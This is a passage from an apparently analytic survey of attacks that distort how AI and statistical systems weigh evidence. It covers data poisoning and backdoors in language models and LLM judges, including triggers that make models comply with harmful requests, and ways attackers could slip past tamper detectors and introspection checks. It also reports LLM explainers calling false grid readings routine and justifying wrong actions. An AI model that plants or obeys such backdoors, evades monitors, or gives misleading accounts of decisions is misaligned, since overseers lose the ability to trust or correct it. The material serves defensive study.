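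Neither study ran a detector against these attacks in its main experiments. The studies show that an attack can succeed with a few changes, but not that a reasonable check would miss them. Carreau and colleagues consider removing duplicate records as a defence, but point out that real datasets often contain genuine duplicates and that an attacker could use only deletions instead. Influence diagnostics, which measure how far a conclusion depends on a few records, are a more obvious check. The simplest deletion attack essentially uses one of these diagnostics to choose which records to delete.

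### False readings that look ordinary

A small number of changes is only one way to define a discreet attack. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, make the plausibility of the false evidence part of the attacker's goal. Their attacker forges readings for a model in which all the variables follow a joint normal distribution. The attacker tries to maximise

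a · (distance between the true and false conclusions) + b · (log density of the false readings under the model)

where a and b express how much the attacker cares about doing damage and about avoiding detection. Arce and colleagues, by contrast, keep an altered input close to the original, which doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the new input as ordinary.

In a normal distribution, the model's uncertainty about the unobserved variables depends on which variables are observed, not on their values. An attacker who falsifies the readings can therefore move the model's estimate without changing its stated uncertainty.

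Suppose a model estimates the wear on a machine from its temperature. Both quantities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A temperature of 1 gives an estimated wear of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. If an attacker replaces the reading with −1, the estimate becomes −0.8, and the standard deviation is still 0.6. The false reading is just as probable as the true one, because the distribution is symmetric around 0, so an alarm for surprising evidence would respond the same way to both.

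This example has only one reading. If there were several correlated readings, forging one of them would be easier to notice. Caballero and colleagues tested their attacks on estimates of property values and interest rates and on a signal-processing task. The attacks generally did substantial damage, but forging certain subsets of the data gained the attacker little. The results also depended on how well the attacker knew the model, which suggests that keeping a model's parameters secret may be a defence.

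### A power-grid agent and its explainers

A written explanation might reveal false evidence even if stated uncertainty doesn't. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using an active-inference agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. At each hourly step, a separate language model receives the agent's previous belief, the latest reading, the updated belief, a forecast and the chosen action, then writes one sentence explaining the action to a human operator.

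For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts (MW) to every demand reading, about one and a half times the agent's usual error of 403 MW. They kept the offset just above that error because, they argue, any threshold detector would catch a much larger one. The agent combines each reading with what it already expected, so its belief shifted gradually. By the tenth step, the belief was off by 490 MW, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. It recovered within three steps after the attack ended.

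Raval and colleagues collected an explanation for each of the ten steps from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini. They counted an explanation as a warning if it mentioned a discrepancy, called the reading suspect or recommended checking it. None of the 30 explanations did. At the tenth step the reading was 52,780 MW when true demand was 52,180 MW, and GPT-4o described the agent's decision to increase generation as routine.

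The attack changed the readings but not the agent's likelihoods, like the inverted wire on the fault monitor. The explanations accurately described the agent's belief about the grid, but that belief was false. An explainer that only describes an agent's reasoning can't correct an error in the agent's evidence.

The experiment has several limits, most of which Raval and colleagues acknowledge:

- They tried only one size of offset, so the explainers might notice a larger one.
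- They didn't run a simple statistical detector for comparison. If such a detector would also miss a shift of 490 MW, the result says little about language models.
- The prompt discouraged numerical checking by telling the explainer to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics.
- Each explanation covered a single step, so the explainer couldn't see that ten readings in a row were high.
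- They didn't test whether the explanations would mislead a human operator.

They don't mention the age of the models, but GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both date from 2024, and newer models might do better.

The explainers also had little information. In another example from the same study, true demand rose by about 1,080 MW in an hour, so an extra 600 MW in one reading may not have looked unusual. The result may reflect this lack of information as much as the explainers' ability.

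In a second, more informative experiment, Raval and colleagues selected 20 steps for each explainer at which the agent acted in the wrong direction, although its own planner rated an opposite action more highly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. In one case, the agent reduced generation although the forecast in the prompt was higher than current demand. Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent expected demand to fall.

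This time the explainer had figures that contradicted its explanation. But the prompt encouraged a justification by presenting the action as a deliberate choice and asking for the reason. The researchers also kept no full record of how they selected the cases. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a fluent explanation from such a system is clearly weak evidence that the agent acted sensibly, even when nobody has attacked it.

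### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Language models learn from vast amounts of public text, some of which an attacker could write. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

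Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary training documents. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model should write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

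The success of other backdoors also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. One backdoor made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German after a trigger. Others, added during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

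These experiments changed the models' output, but none of them showed a change in how a model weighs evidence. The models' likelihoods did change in a narrow sense, because a poisoned model gives random text a much higher probability after the trigger. But the model doesn't use that probability to decide between hypotheses. Gibberish is also easy to notice, so this attack stays hidden only until someone uses the trigger.

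It is also unclear whether so few documents could change the weight of ordinary evidence. If a made-up word appears in 250 spam messages and no clean ones, a simple word-counting spam filter will treat it as strong evidence of spam, however much other mail it has learned from. But "invoice" is common in legitimate mail, so the number of altered messages needed to change its weight grows with the amount of mail. In the earlier example, reversing which way it counted as evidence took 190 altered messages out of 1,000 spam messages. With ten times as much mail of each kind, it would take 1,900.

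If neural networks behave like the spam filter, a fixed number of documents may be enough to plant a rare trigger but not to change how a model interprets common evidence everywhere. An attacker would then have good reason to prefer a backdoor. This is an inference that Souly and colleagues did not test.

### Changing a language model's stated uncertainty

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor that changes how confident a language model is without changing its answer. They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When the trigger was present, training pushed each model's probabilities toward an even spread over the options while keeping its original answer the most likely. The trigger could be a short string, a slight change of wording or a rewrite of the question in the style of Shakespeare.

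The short string increased uncertainty on every test question in three of the models and on 97.2% of questions in the fourth, Yi-34B. The attack also worked on medical questions, which weren't part of the fine-tuning, but its success rate on Mistral-7B dropped to 57.2%. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral-7B and was 100% for the other three.

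To calculate these rates, Zeng and colleagues used two measures of uncertainty, counted any increase, however small, as a success, and reported the lower of the two rates. A rate of 100% therefore means that the model became less certain every time, not that it became completely unsure.

The attack makes good answers look unreliable, which could do harm in a system that discards uncertain answers or sends them to a person for review. Someone covertly attacking likelihoods would more often want the model to give a wrong answer with normal confidence, and this experiment didn't include that kind of attack.

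It also doesn't establish that the models weighed evidence differently. Suppose the fault monitor starts with odds of 1 to 9 in favour of a fault and then receives two warning signals that should raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If an attacker shrank the final log odds to a tenth, the probability would be about 0.55, so the monitor would be less certain but would still rate a fault more likely than not. If the attacker instead shrank the weight of each signal to a tenth, the probability would be about 0.15, and the monitor would conclude that there was probably no fault.

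Discounting evidence can change a model's answer when the prior favors a different one, whereas flattening the final probabilities never does. The models mostly kept their answers, which fits flattening better. But this is weak evidence, because training pushed them to keep those answers, and many of the questions tested general knowledge rather than the ability to combine several pieces of evidence. The cause is clearer in the attack on the simulated regression, where uncertainty increased because the attacker had changed the weight of particular records.

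### Poisoned judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, for example to compare two chatbots or to filter out harmful requests. Judging is close to ordinary inference, since the model draws a conclusion from the text it is given. *BadJudge* (2025) examines backdoors planted in these judges by an attacker who also controls one of the systems being judged.

*BadJudge* reports that poisoning 1% of a judge's training data, with a single token as the trigger, tripled the score of the attacker's system. With 10% of the data poisoned, a toxicity judge classified toxic prompts as harmless 89% of the time. A judge that ranks documents for a search system put the poisoned document first 97% of the time. The paper considers attackers with different levels of access, from someone who can only plant text on the web to someone who can alter the judge's weights. It also reports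 that merging the judge with other models is a promising defence that takes little compute.

Of the language-model attacks described here, this one comes closest to likelihood tampering. The toxic words are still in the prompt, and the judge reaches a false conclusion about them. Someone who saw only the verdict would have no reason to doubt it. But the backdoor could work in at least three ways, and the success rates alone don't distinguish them:

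| How the trigger might work | Effect of adding more toxic text to the prompt |
|---|---|
| It acts as strong evidence that the prompt is harmless | The judge eventually calls the prompt toxic |
| It reverses the weight of the other evidence | The judge becomes more certain that the prompt is harmless |
| It produces a fixed verdict | The verdict and its probability stay the same |

Reversing the weight of the other evidence would be likelihood tampering in the fullest sense, while fixing the verdict would change only the output, because the judge would no longer be using the evidence. The judge still caught 11% of toxic prompts. If those were mostly the most toxic ones, the trigger was probably acting as evidence that enough toxic text could outweigh.

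## Whether a compromised system can notice

The researchers in these demonstrations never asked the attacked system whether anything was wrong with it. Philosophers have studied a human version of this question, asking what someone should conclude when she learns that her reasoning may be impaired.

### A pilot short of oxygen

Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, can impair people's judgement while they still feel clear-headed. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. He argues that she should become much less confident in her answer, even if the altitude hasn't affected her and the calculation is correct. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the pilot's instrument readings support a probability of 0.99 either that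 she has enough fuel or that she doesn't, but pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time.

Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she is reasoning. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) contrasts this with ordinary evidence, such as an updated weather forecast. She may have to change her mind about tomorrow's weather because of the new forecast, but it doesn't suggest that she reasoned badly yesterday.

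Higher-order evidence has other odd features, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It depends on who has it. A colleague on the ground who reads the same dials has no reason to doubt his own answer. It would also cast the same doubt on any answer the pilot had reached. And many philosophers think she must set her calculation aside when she judges how reliable she is. Otherwise she could argue that she must be immune to hypoxia, because the calculation shows there is enough fuel and that is the answer she gave.

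A system with tampered likelihoods resembles this pilot, because its confidence stays normal while its conclusions go wrong. But Elga distinguishes between breaking one's own standards of reasoning, as the hypoxic pilot does, and having different standards. He imagines parents who tossed a coin and gave their infant twins different treatments, which made arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive to Jill and less persuasive to Jack. This is close to likelihood tampering, since the twins now give the same evidence different weight. Jill can check her reasoning as carefully as she likes and find that it meets her standards.

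Elga argues that learning about such an influence gives Jill no reason for doubt beyond the general worry that a coherent set of beliefs can be wrong. By contrast, he thinks someone who learns that a coin toss decided whether all her experiences would be fake should doubt them, because people can step back from appearances and treat them as inputs. In the fault monitor example, the fake experiences correspond to an inverted wire, and Jill's treatment corresponds to a false table of likelihoods.

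Elga's verdict on Jill seems too lenient for a monitor that has been tampered with. An attacker chooses likelihoods because they mislead, whereas a coin toss doesn't favour bad standards over good ones. A monitor that learned an adversary had written its likelihood table would have a reason to distrust its own conclusions, even if each one followed from the table.

### Recalibrating by track record

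Knowing that one is unreliable doesn't settle how far to change one's mind. Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, develops a framework for using information about one's own reliability. The idea is to treat oneself like a measuring instrument. Someone who knows that a thermometer reads two degrees too high subtracts two degrees, and a person can correct her confidence in the same way:

confidence in q, given that I believe q to degree x and that q is true in a proportion y of such cases = y

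The pilot who was 0.99 confident would drop to about 0.5. Roush defends the framework with the Principal Principle, which says a person's confidence should match the objective chances she knows about. The framework requires giving up a common Bayesian assumption that a rational person always regards her present degree of belief as the right one.

When the prior odds are even, recalibration works very well on the monitor with swapped likelihoods. It changes the false 0.9 after silence to 0.1 and the false 0.1 after a signal to 0.9, so the monitor's conclusions are sound again even though its likelihood table is still wrong.

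But it does nothing for the neutralised monitor, whose constant verdict of 0.1 matches its track record perfectly.

Backdoors cause a different problem because the record mixes sound verdicts with false ones. Suppose a trigger swaps the likelihoods for one machine in a hundred, again at even odds. Among the machines that the monitor gives a 0.9 probability of being faulty, about 89.2% are faulty. Recalibration would lower its confidence to 0.892 for all of them, including the triggered machines, of which only 10% are faulty. A track record from before the attack wouldn't help either, because it would support trusting the new verdicts as well as the old ones.

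### The case for ignoring the altimeter

Some philosophers think the altitude shouldn't change the pilot's mind about the fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for this by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. If the instrument readings logically guarantee that there is enough fuel, they still do after the pilot looks at the altimeter. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence guarantees, then a rule telling her to suspend judgement tells her to violate that requirement. The requirement could include an exception for impaired reasoners, but a person can also have grounds to doubt whether she is applying the exception properly, so the exception would need an exception of its own.

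Philosophers who accept this conclusion disagree about how the pilot should regard her own judgment. Some say she should be confident about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. Others say she should dismiss the worry about hypoxia altogether. Critics think it would be reckless to act on either view by taking off over the Pacific with passengers.

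Sophie Horowitz's objection to the first view is especially relevant to machines. If the pilot may keep relying on her answers, she can check a series of her calculations against those same answers, find that every one was right, and conclude that hypoxia has never affected her. Similarly, a fault monitor that checked its verdicts against those same verdicts would find no errors.

Still, the sceptics about higher-order evidence are right that doubt can reduce accuracy. Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield both point out that it predictably does so for an ideal reasoner, because it moves her away from what her other evidence supports. An attacker could exploit this without changing the monitor's table, by falsely warning the monitor that it is right only half the time. The monitor would then give every machine a probability of 0.5, which would make its output useless.

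But the argument is little help to a system that has been attacked. Lasonen-Aarnio's pilot has calculated correctly, so she can follow her evidence by sticking to her answer. The swapped monitor can't follow its evidence this way, because it uses the false table to work out what that evidence supports.

### Giving the monitor a hypothesis about tampering

The rules of probability limit how far a system can doubt itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains that a coherent reasoner who knows what she believes can't regard herself as an anti-expert, meaning someone who believes a claim when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. The same holds for degrees of belief. If the monitor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a fault, it must assign 0.1 to the machine being sound, so it can't put the chance that this verdict is wrong above 0.1, even though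 the actual chance for the swapped monitor is 0.9.

A compromised system could coherently accept that its past verdicts were wrong. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out, unreliability that a reasoner attributes only to her past self gives her no reason to revise what she believes now. *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* adds that, as a consequence of Dawid's work on calibration, a coherent forecaster must not revise her forecasts because of a finite track record, however bad it looks. Roush's approach avoids this consequence.

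A Bayesian can also respond by adding a hypothesis to the model. Let T be the hypothesis that someone has reversed the monitor's table, and I the hypothesis that the table is intact.

If a monitor's model doesn't include T, the hypothesis that someone has tampered with the monitor, it in effect gives T prior odds of zero. Multiplying zero by any finite likelihood ratio still gives zero, so no evidence can raise those odds.

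Suppose instead that the swapped monitor gives T a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. If a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, signals alone won't change this probability, but learning which machines were actually faulty will. Each machine that signals and proves to be faulty multiplies the odds of T by nine, so after four of them the odds are about 6.6 to 1 in favour of T.

But the monitor also has to learn the outcome from evidence. Suppose a mechanic who is right 95% of the time reports on each machine. If the attacker swapped only the sensor's entries in the table, a signal followed by a report of "faulty" has a probability of 0.43 under T and 0.07 under I, so each such pair multiplies the odds of tampering by about six. If the attacker also swapped the entries for the mechanic's reports, the two probabilities are reversed. Each pair then divides the odds by about six, and the monitor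 becomes steadily more certain that its sensor table is intact. It could add the hypothesis that both sets of entries are reversed, but that hypothesis makes the same predictions as "both are correct", so the evidence would never favour it.

An attacker with access to the table could probably also set the prior for T to zero. If no evidence can change the probability of T, including T only makes the monitor's verdicts less confident. For example, a permanent 5% suspicion of a swap lowers every verdict of 0.9 to 0.86, whether or not anyone has attacked.

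A tamper hypothesis therefore helps only if the system gets some evidence about tampering and interprets it using likelihoods the attacker didn't change. One can list the entries the attacker changed in a simple monitor, but it is much less clear which parts of a neural network remain sound and whether they could detect the change.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Concept injection experiments test whether a network has any such route from an internal change to its own reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used activation steering to add a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", then asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, answered that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It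 reported the injection at the start of its answer, before its own words could have revealed the concept.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with almost no false alarms. The other models Lindsey tested did worse. He stresses that the models usually fail, and that a model may invent the details it adds, such as a claim that the thought felt unusually intense.

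Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how an attacker might defeat this ability. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it were the model's answer. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word, so an attacker who can write to those activations can also make an inserted word seem intended.

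*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's answers can understate what its activations contain. The researchers injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed them and asked about the injection in the second turn. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. They then used a logit lens, which translates the activity of intermediate layers into word probabilities. In the informative conditions, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the final two or three layers.

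Adding a document to the prompt raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only to 0.8%. The document explained how a model could have access to its earlier internal states and summarized Lindsey's results.

Other results don't fit the idea that adding a tamper hypothesis causes this effect. When the prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text worked as well as any other text, with 84% accuracy (chance is 50%). In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

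Post-training seems to explain some of models' tendency to answer "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, detects injections. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise produce a default answer of "no". Without post-training, the model can't detect injections, and it answers "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In a second family of models, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the directions in Gemma's activations that make it refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

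Developers can also train models to detect injected concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Training raised their best model's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the trained model named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven raised a false alarm on clean inputs in this test.

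| Study | Model | Says yes after an injection | Says yes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, best setting | About 20% | Almost never |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | The same model, informative document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
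| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same model, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned to detect | 95.5% | 0% |

These are likelihoods too, and an owner can use them to weigh a model's answer. If Opus 4.1 misses 80% of injections, a "no" lowers the odds of an injection by only about 20%. A "yes" from a model that almost never raises a false alarm is much stronger evidence. For Gemma with refusal removed, a "yes" multiplies the odds by about nine, but if one conversation in a thousand contained an injection, only about one "yes" in 115 would be correct.

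A more important weakness for a defender is that the fine-tuned models' detection depends on the direction of the injected vector. Gemma 2 9B detected about 90% or more of the vectors that closely resembled those from training, between 1% and 9% of vectors produced by other standard methods, and no random vectors, which the models had been trained to ignore. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose a direction it didn't cover.

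Learning to detect steering also didn't protect the models from it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained version of each gave those answers more often than the original. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering made the original models produce gibberish, while the trained ones gave fluent wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the signal behind a model's report of steering doesn't feed back into the computation that picks its answers, so the model can report the steering and still answer wrongly.

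### Noticing an intervention or just something odd

If an injection makes a model say "yes" to everything, a "yes" doesn't show that the model has noticed anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested for this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared how far an injection shifted the model towards "yes" on questions about injected thoughts and on unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater. Across 40 settings, the two shifts were almost the same size and had a correlation of 0.999, so a general bias towards "yes" explained the model's apparent introspection.

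Larger models pass that test. Lindsey used similar control questions and found no general shift towards "yes" in Opus 4 and 4.1. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no shift on questions with obvious answers. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, it rose more on these questions than on the question about injection.

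Hahami and colleagues therefore switched to a task where saying yes can't help. They injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and injection strength, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was right about 88% of the time, against 20% by guessing, and models from the newer Gemma 4 family also beat chance. With ten sentences, and averaged over all layers and strengths, the same Llama scored 16.8%, against 10% by guessing. The best-case results may not hold in an attack, because the attacker chooses the layer and strength.

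*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two very large open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection 53.9% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection, though so few trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. It named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and about three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

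Lederman and Mahowald also asked control questions. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought. Even at one of the better layers, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, but it said "yes" to the real question more often than to any of the control questions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that Qwen does detect something. They think it registers that something is unusual and then guesses what.

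In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask whether even this limited detection reflects the model's internal state. Every injection in Lindsey's design also makes the trial unusual, so a model could pass by detecting only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could distinguish the two kinds of interference. Llama still favoured "injection", and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

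A finding by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also supports this. In some prompts, they falsely told the model that researchers had changed its weights. With the informative document, accuracy was 84% with the false description and 70% with the true one.

Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude because the experiment requires access to a model's activations. They claim only that these tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. An owner who just wants an alarm may not care whether tampering or an unusual prompt set it off, since both are worth knowing about. The cause still matters for the repair.

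### From injected concepts to altered likelihoods

Concept injection is an easy attack for a system to notice, partly because the vectors are strong. After Gemma 2 9B was trained to detect injections, it missed nearly all of those below the vector's normal strength and caught over 90% at twice that strength. The experimenter also adds the vector at only one point, so the later layers still work as they did before and can compare the disturbed activations with the rest of the context.

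Altered weights may not leave any such mismatch. If training has changed how much a warning signal counts, every later activation is the normal result of the network's current weights, and the network contains no earlier standard from which it departs. The model would be in Jill's position, not the pilot's. There is no obvious reason for a detector of unusual states to respond to a state that has become usual. This is an inference, though, and poorly hidden changes might well leave traces.

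The experiments differ from likelihood tampering in other ways. Injecting "bread" makes a topic more prominent without changing what any evidence supports, and if Bigelow and colleagues are right, steering acts on priors. The prompt also usually tells the model that an injection is possible, a warning that a system in ordinary use would not get at the right moment. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* left out the warning and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms rose.

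Experiments on implanted beliefs come closer to testing whether a model can notice altered weights. Models that had learned a false fact from documents usually kept to it, even when told that their training had included something false. This gives less reason to expect that a model will notice such changes if asked.

The other is about whether models can describe how much something influences them. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which models had to predict, from examples, how strongly their stored knowledge would compete with contrary evidence in the prompt. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three 42% to 54% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well or better. The models could therefore have based their predictions on the names, without using any information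 about how they weigh evidence.

In a more encouraging study, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. According to Singh and colleagues, the models then reported those weights accurately, and the controls made it unlikely that the models had worked out the weights from the input. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling something learned in training instead of observing themselves as they decided.

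A model with altered likelihoods might fail to detect the change but still state them correctly when asked, which would be enough for an owner checking for tampering. The swapped fault monitor, for instance, would report its false table accurately to any engineer who asked for it. This method fails if the attacker has trained the model to give a different answer, and it would miss a backdoor unless the question happened to contain the trigger.

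## Detection from outcomes, redundant sources and data audits

An owner who can't rely on a system's answers about itself can check its conclusions against later events, another source or its training data. Each check depends on something the owner assumes is sound, and an attacker who controls that part can get past the check. Figures below without a named source come from worked examples, not experiments.

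### Comparing verdicts with outcomes

A calibration test gathers the cases in which a system gave a probability of, say, 0.9 and counts how often it was right. A likelihood-ratio test compares two explanations of that count. One is that the stated probability p is correct, and the other is that the true rate is q. Each labelled case, meaning one whose outcome somebody has found out, favours one explanation over the other. If q is correct, the average gain in log evidence per case is

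q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

Suppose the fault monitor with swapped likelihoods gives a fault probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1. Each machine that proves to be sound multiplies the evidence against the monitor by nine, and each faulty one divides it by nine. The natural log of the evidence therefore grows by an average of 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76, per case. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 has a log of about 6.9, so four labelled cases should be enough to reach it. If the true probability is 0.8 instead, the average gain is only 0.044 per case.

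| What is wrong with verdicts of 90% | Labelled cases for expected evidence of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The true rate is 10% | 4 |
| The true rate is 80% | 156 |
| The true rate is 10% in one case in 10,000, and the owner can later pick out the affected cases | 40,000 |
| The same attack, but the owner can't pick them out | 190 million |

The last figure is so large because the affected cases lower the overall rate only from 90% to 89.992%. Outcome tests therefore work very well against a crude attack but badly against a rare backdoor.

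An owner who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can still test a list of candidate features. With a million candidates, a few will match some errors by luck, so the owner should demand evidence a million times stronger than for a single candidate. That takes surprisingly little extra data, about 12 affected cases instead of four, or roughly 120,000 labelled cases in all. But the search works only if the trigger is on the list.

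Most owners would rather monitor a system continuously than wait for a fixed number of cases. Classical calibration tests don't allow this, because checking after every case and stopping when the result looks bad raises too many false alarms. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) propose tests that remain valid no matter when the observer stops. The tests use e-values, which measure evidence against a claim and average at most 1 if the claim is true.

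The running evidence against the fault monitor is an e-value. If the monitor's 0.9 is correct, the average factor per case is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9, which is 1. The chance that the product of these factors ever reaches 1,000 is then at most one in 1,000, however often the owner checks. In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, e-values were about as good at detecting miscalibration as existing tests whose period is fixed in advance.

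*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) multiplies the threshold by e · log k when outcomes arrive k steps after the forecasts. If the owner can check daily verdicts only a week later, a threshold of 1,000 becomes about 5,300. The paper also notes that opposite errors can cancel out in pooled results. For example, a monitor that gives every machine in two groups a 0.5 probability of being faulty looks calibrated if 80% of one group and 20% of the other are faulty. Tracking the e-value over time can show which periods to examine more closely, but it doesn't identify the error.

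All these tests assume that the labels are correct and that someone labels the relevant cases. If the owner opens only the machines that the monitor flags, faulty machines that an attack makes look healthy will go unlabelled until they break down. Opening a random sample of unflagged machines would solve this.

The neutralised monitor, which forecasts 0.1 for every machine, passes any calibration test. The owner could detect it by comparing its forecasts with those of a copy, but only if the attacker never touched that copy. Each labelled machine would give an average of 0.21 bits of evidence in favour of the copy, so about 47 machines would give odds of 1,000 to 1.

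### Comparing a model with data it generates

In a posterior predictive check, an analyst fits a model, uses it to generate simulated datasets and compares them with the real data. For example, a model that treats faults as independent would generate few long runs of faulty machines. If the real data contained many such runs, the analyst would have reason to doubt the model.

This check needs no outcomes, but it can't detect an attack that leaves the model's predictive distribution unchanged. Swapping the likelihoods of two equally probable hypotheses is one such attack. The check is also weak against poisoned training data, because the analyst compares the model with the same altered records it learned from.

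Simulation-based calibration tests whether software computes posteriors correctly. The analyst draws a value from the prior, simulates data from that value using the model's likelihood, and runs the software on the simulated data. After many repetitions, the combined posteriors should match the prior, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains. A single run shows little, because even a perfect method leaves the true value outside its 95% interval one time in twenty. Repeating the test many times takes a lot of computing time if the model is slow to fit.

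The test can't show that the likelihood is true. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) limits its claim to inference "within the scope of a given Bayesian joint distribution", and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) also assumes a fixed statistical model. If an analyst uses the swapped table to simulate a thousand machines, each with even odds of being faulty, 500 will signal and only 50 of those will be faulty. The swapped monitor gives each machine that signals a 0.1 probability of a fault, which is right for the simulated machines but wrong for real ones.

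But the test can detect a difference between the nominal and the effective likelihood. Suppose the attacker leaves the table intact and alters the code that reads it. The analyst simulates from the correct table and finds that 450 of the 500 signalling machines are faulty, while the monitor still outputs 0.1. The simulator must read the table without using the altered code, or the simulation and the monitor will have the same error again.

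Ordinary simulation-based calibration tests the software on datasets that are plausible under the prior. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that tests whether the software works for the data an analyst has observed. This version might catch an attacker who altered the software to fail only on data like the victim's, although it is meant for accidental computational errors. It still takes the model and the observed data as given.

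### False readings that agree with each other

Engineers who run power grids have long compared sensors with one another to find bad readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an informed attacker can pass this check. A control centre can't measure everything it wants to know about the grid, so it estimates the unknown quantities x from meter readings z. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues studied,

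z = Hx + e

where e is measurement error and H is a matrix determined by the layout and electrical properties of the grid. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. It raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

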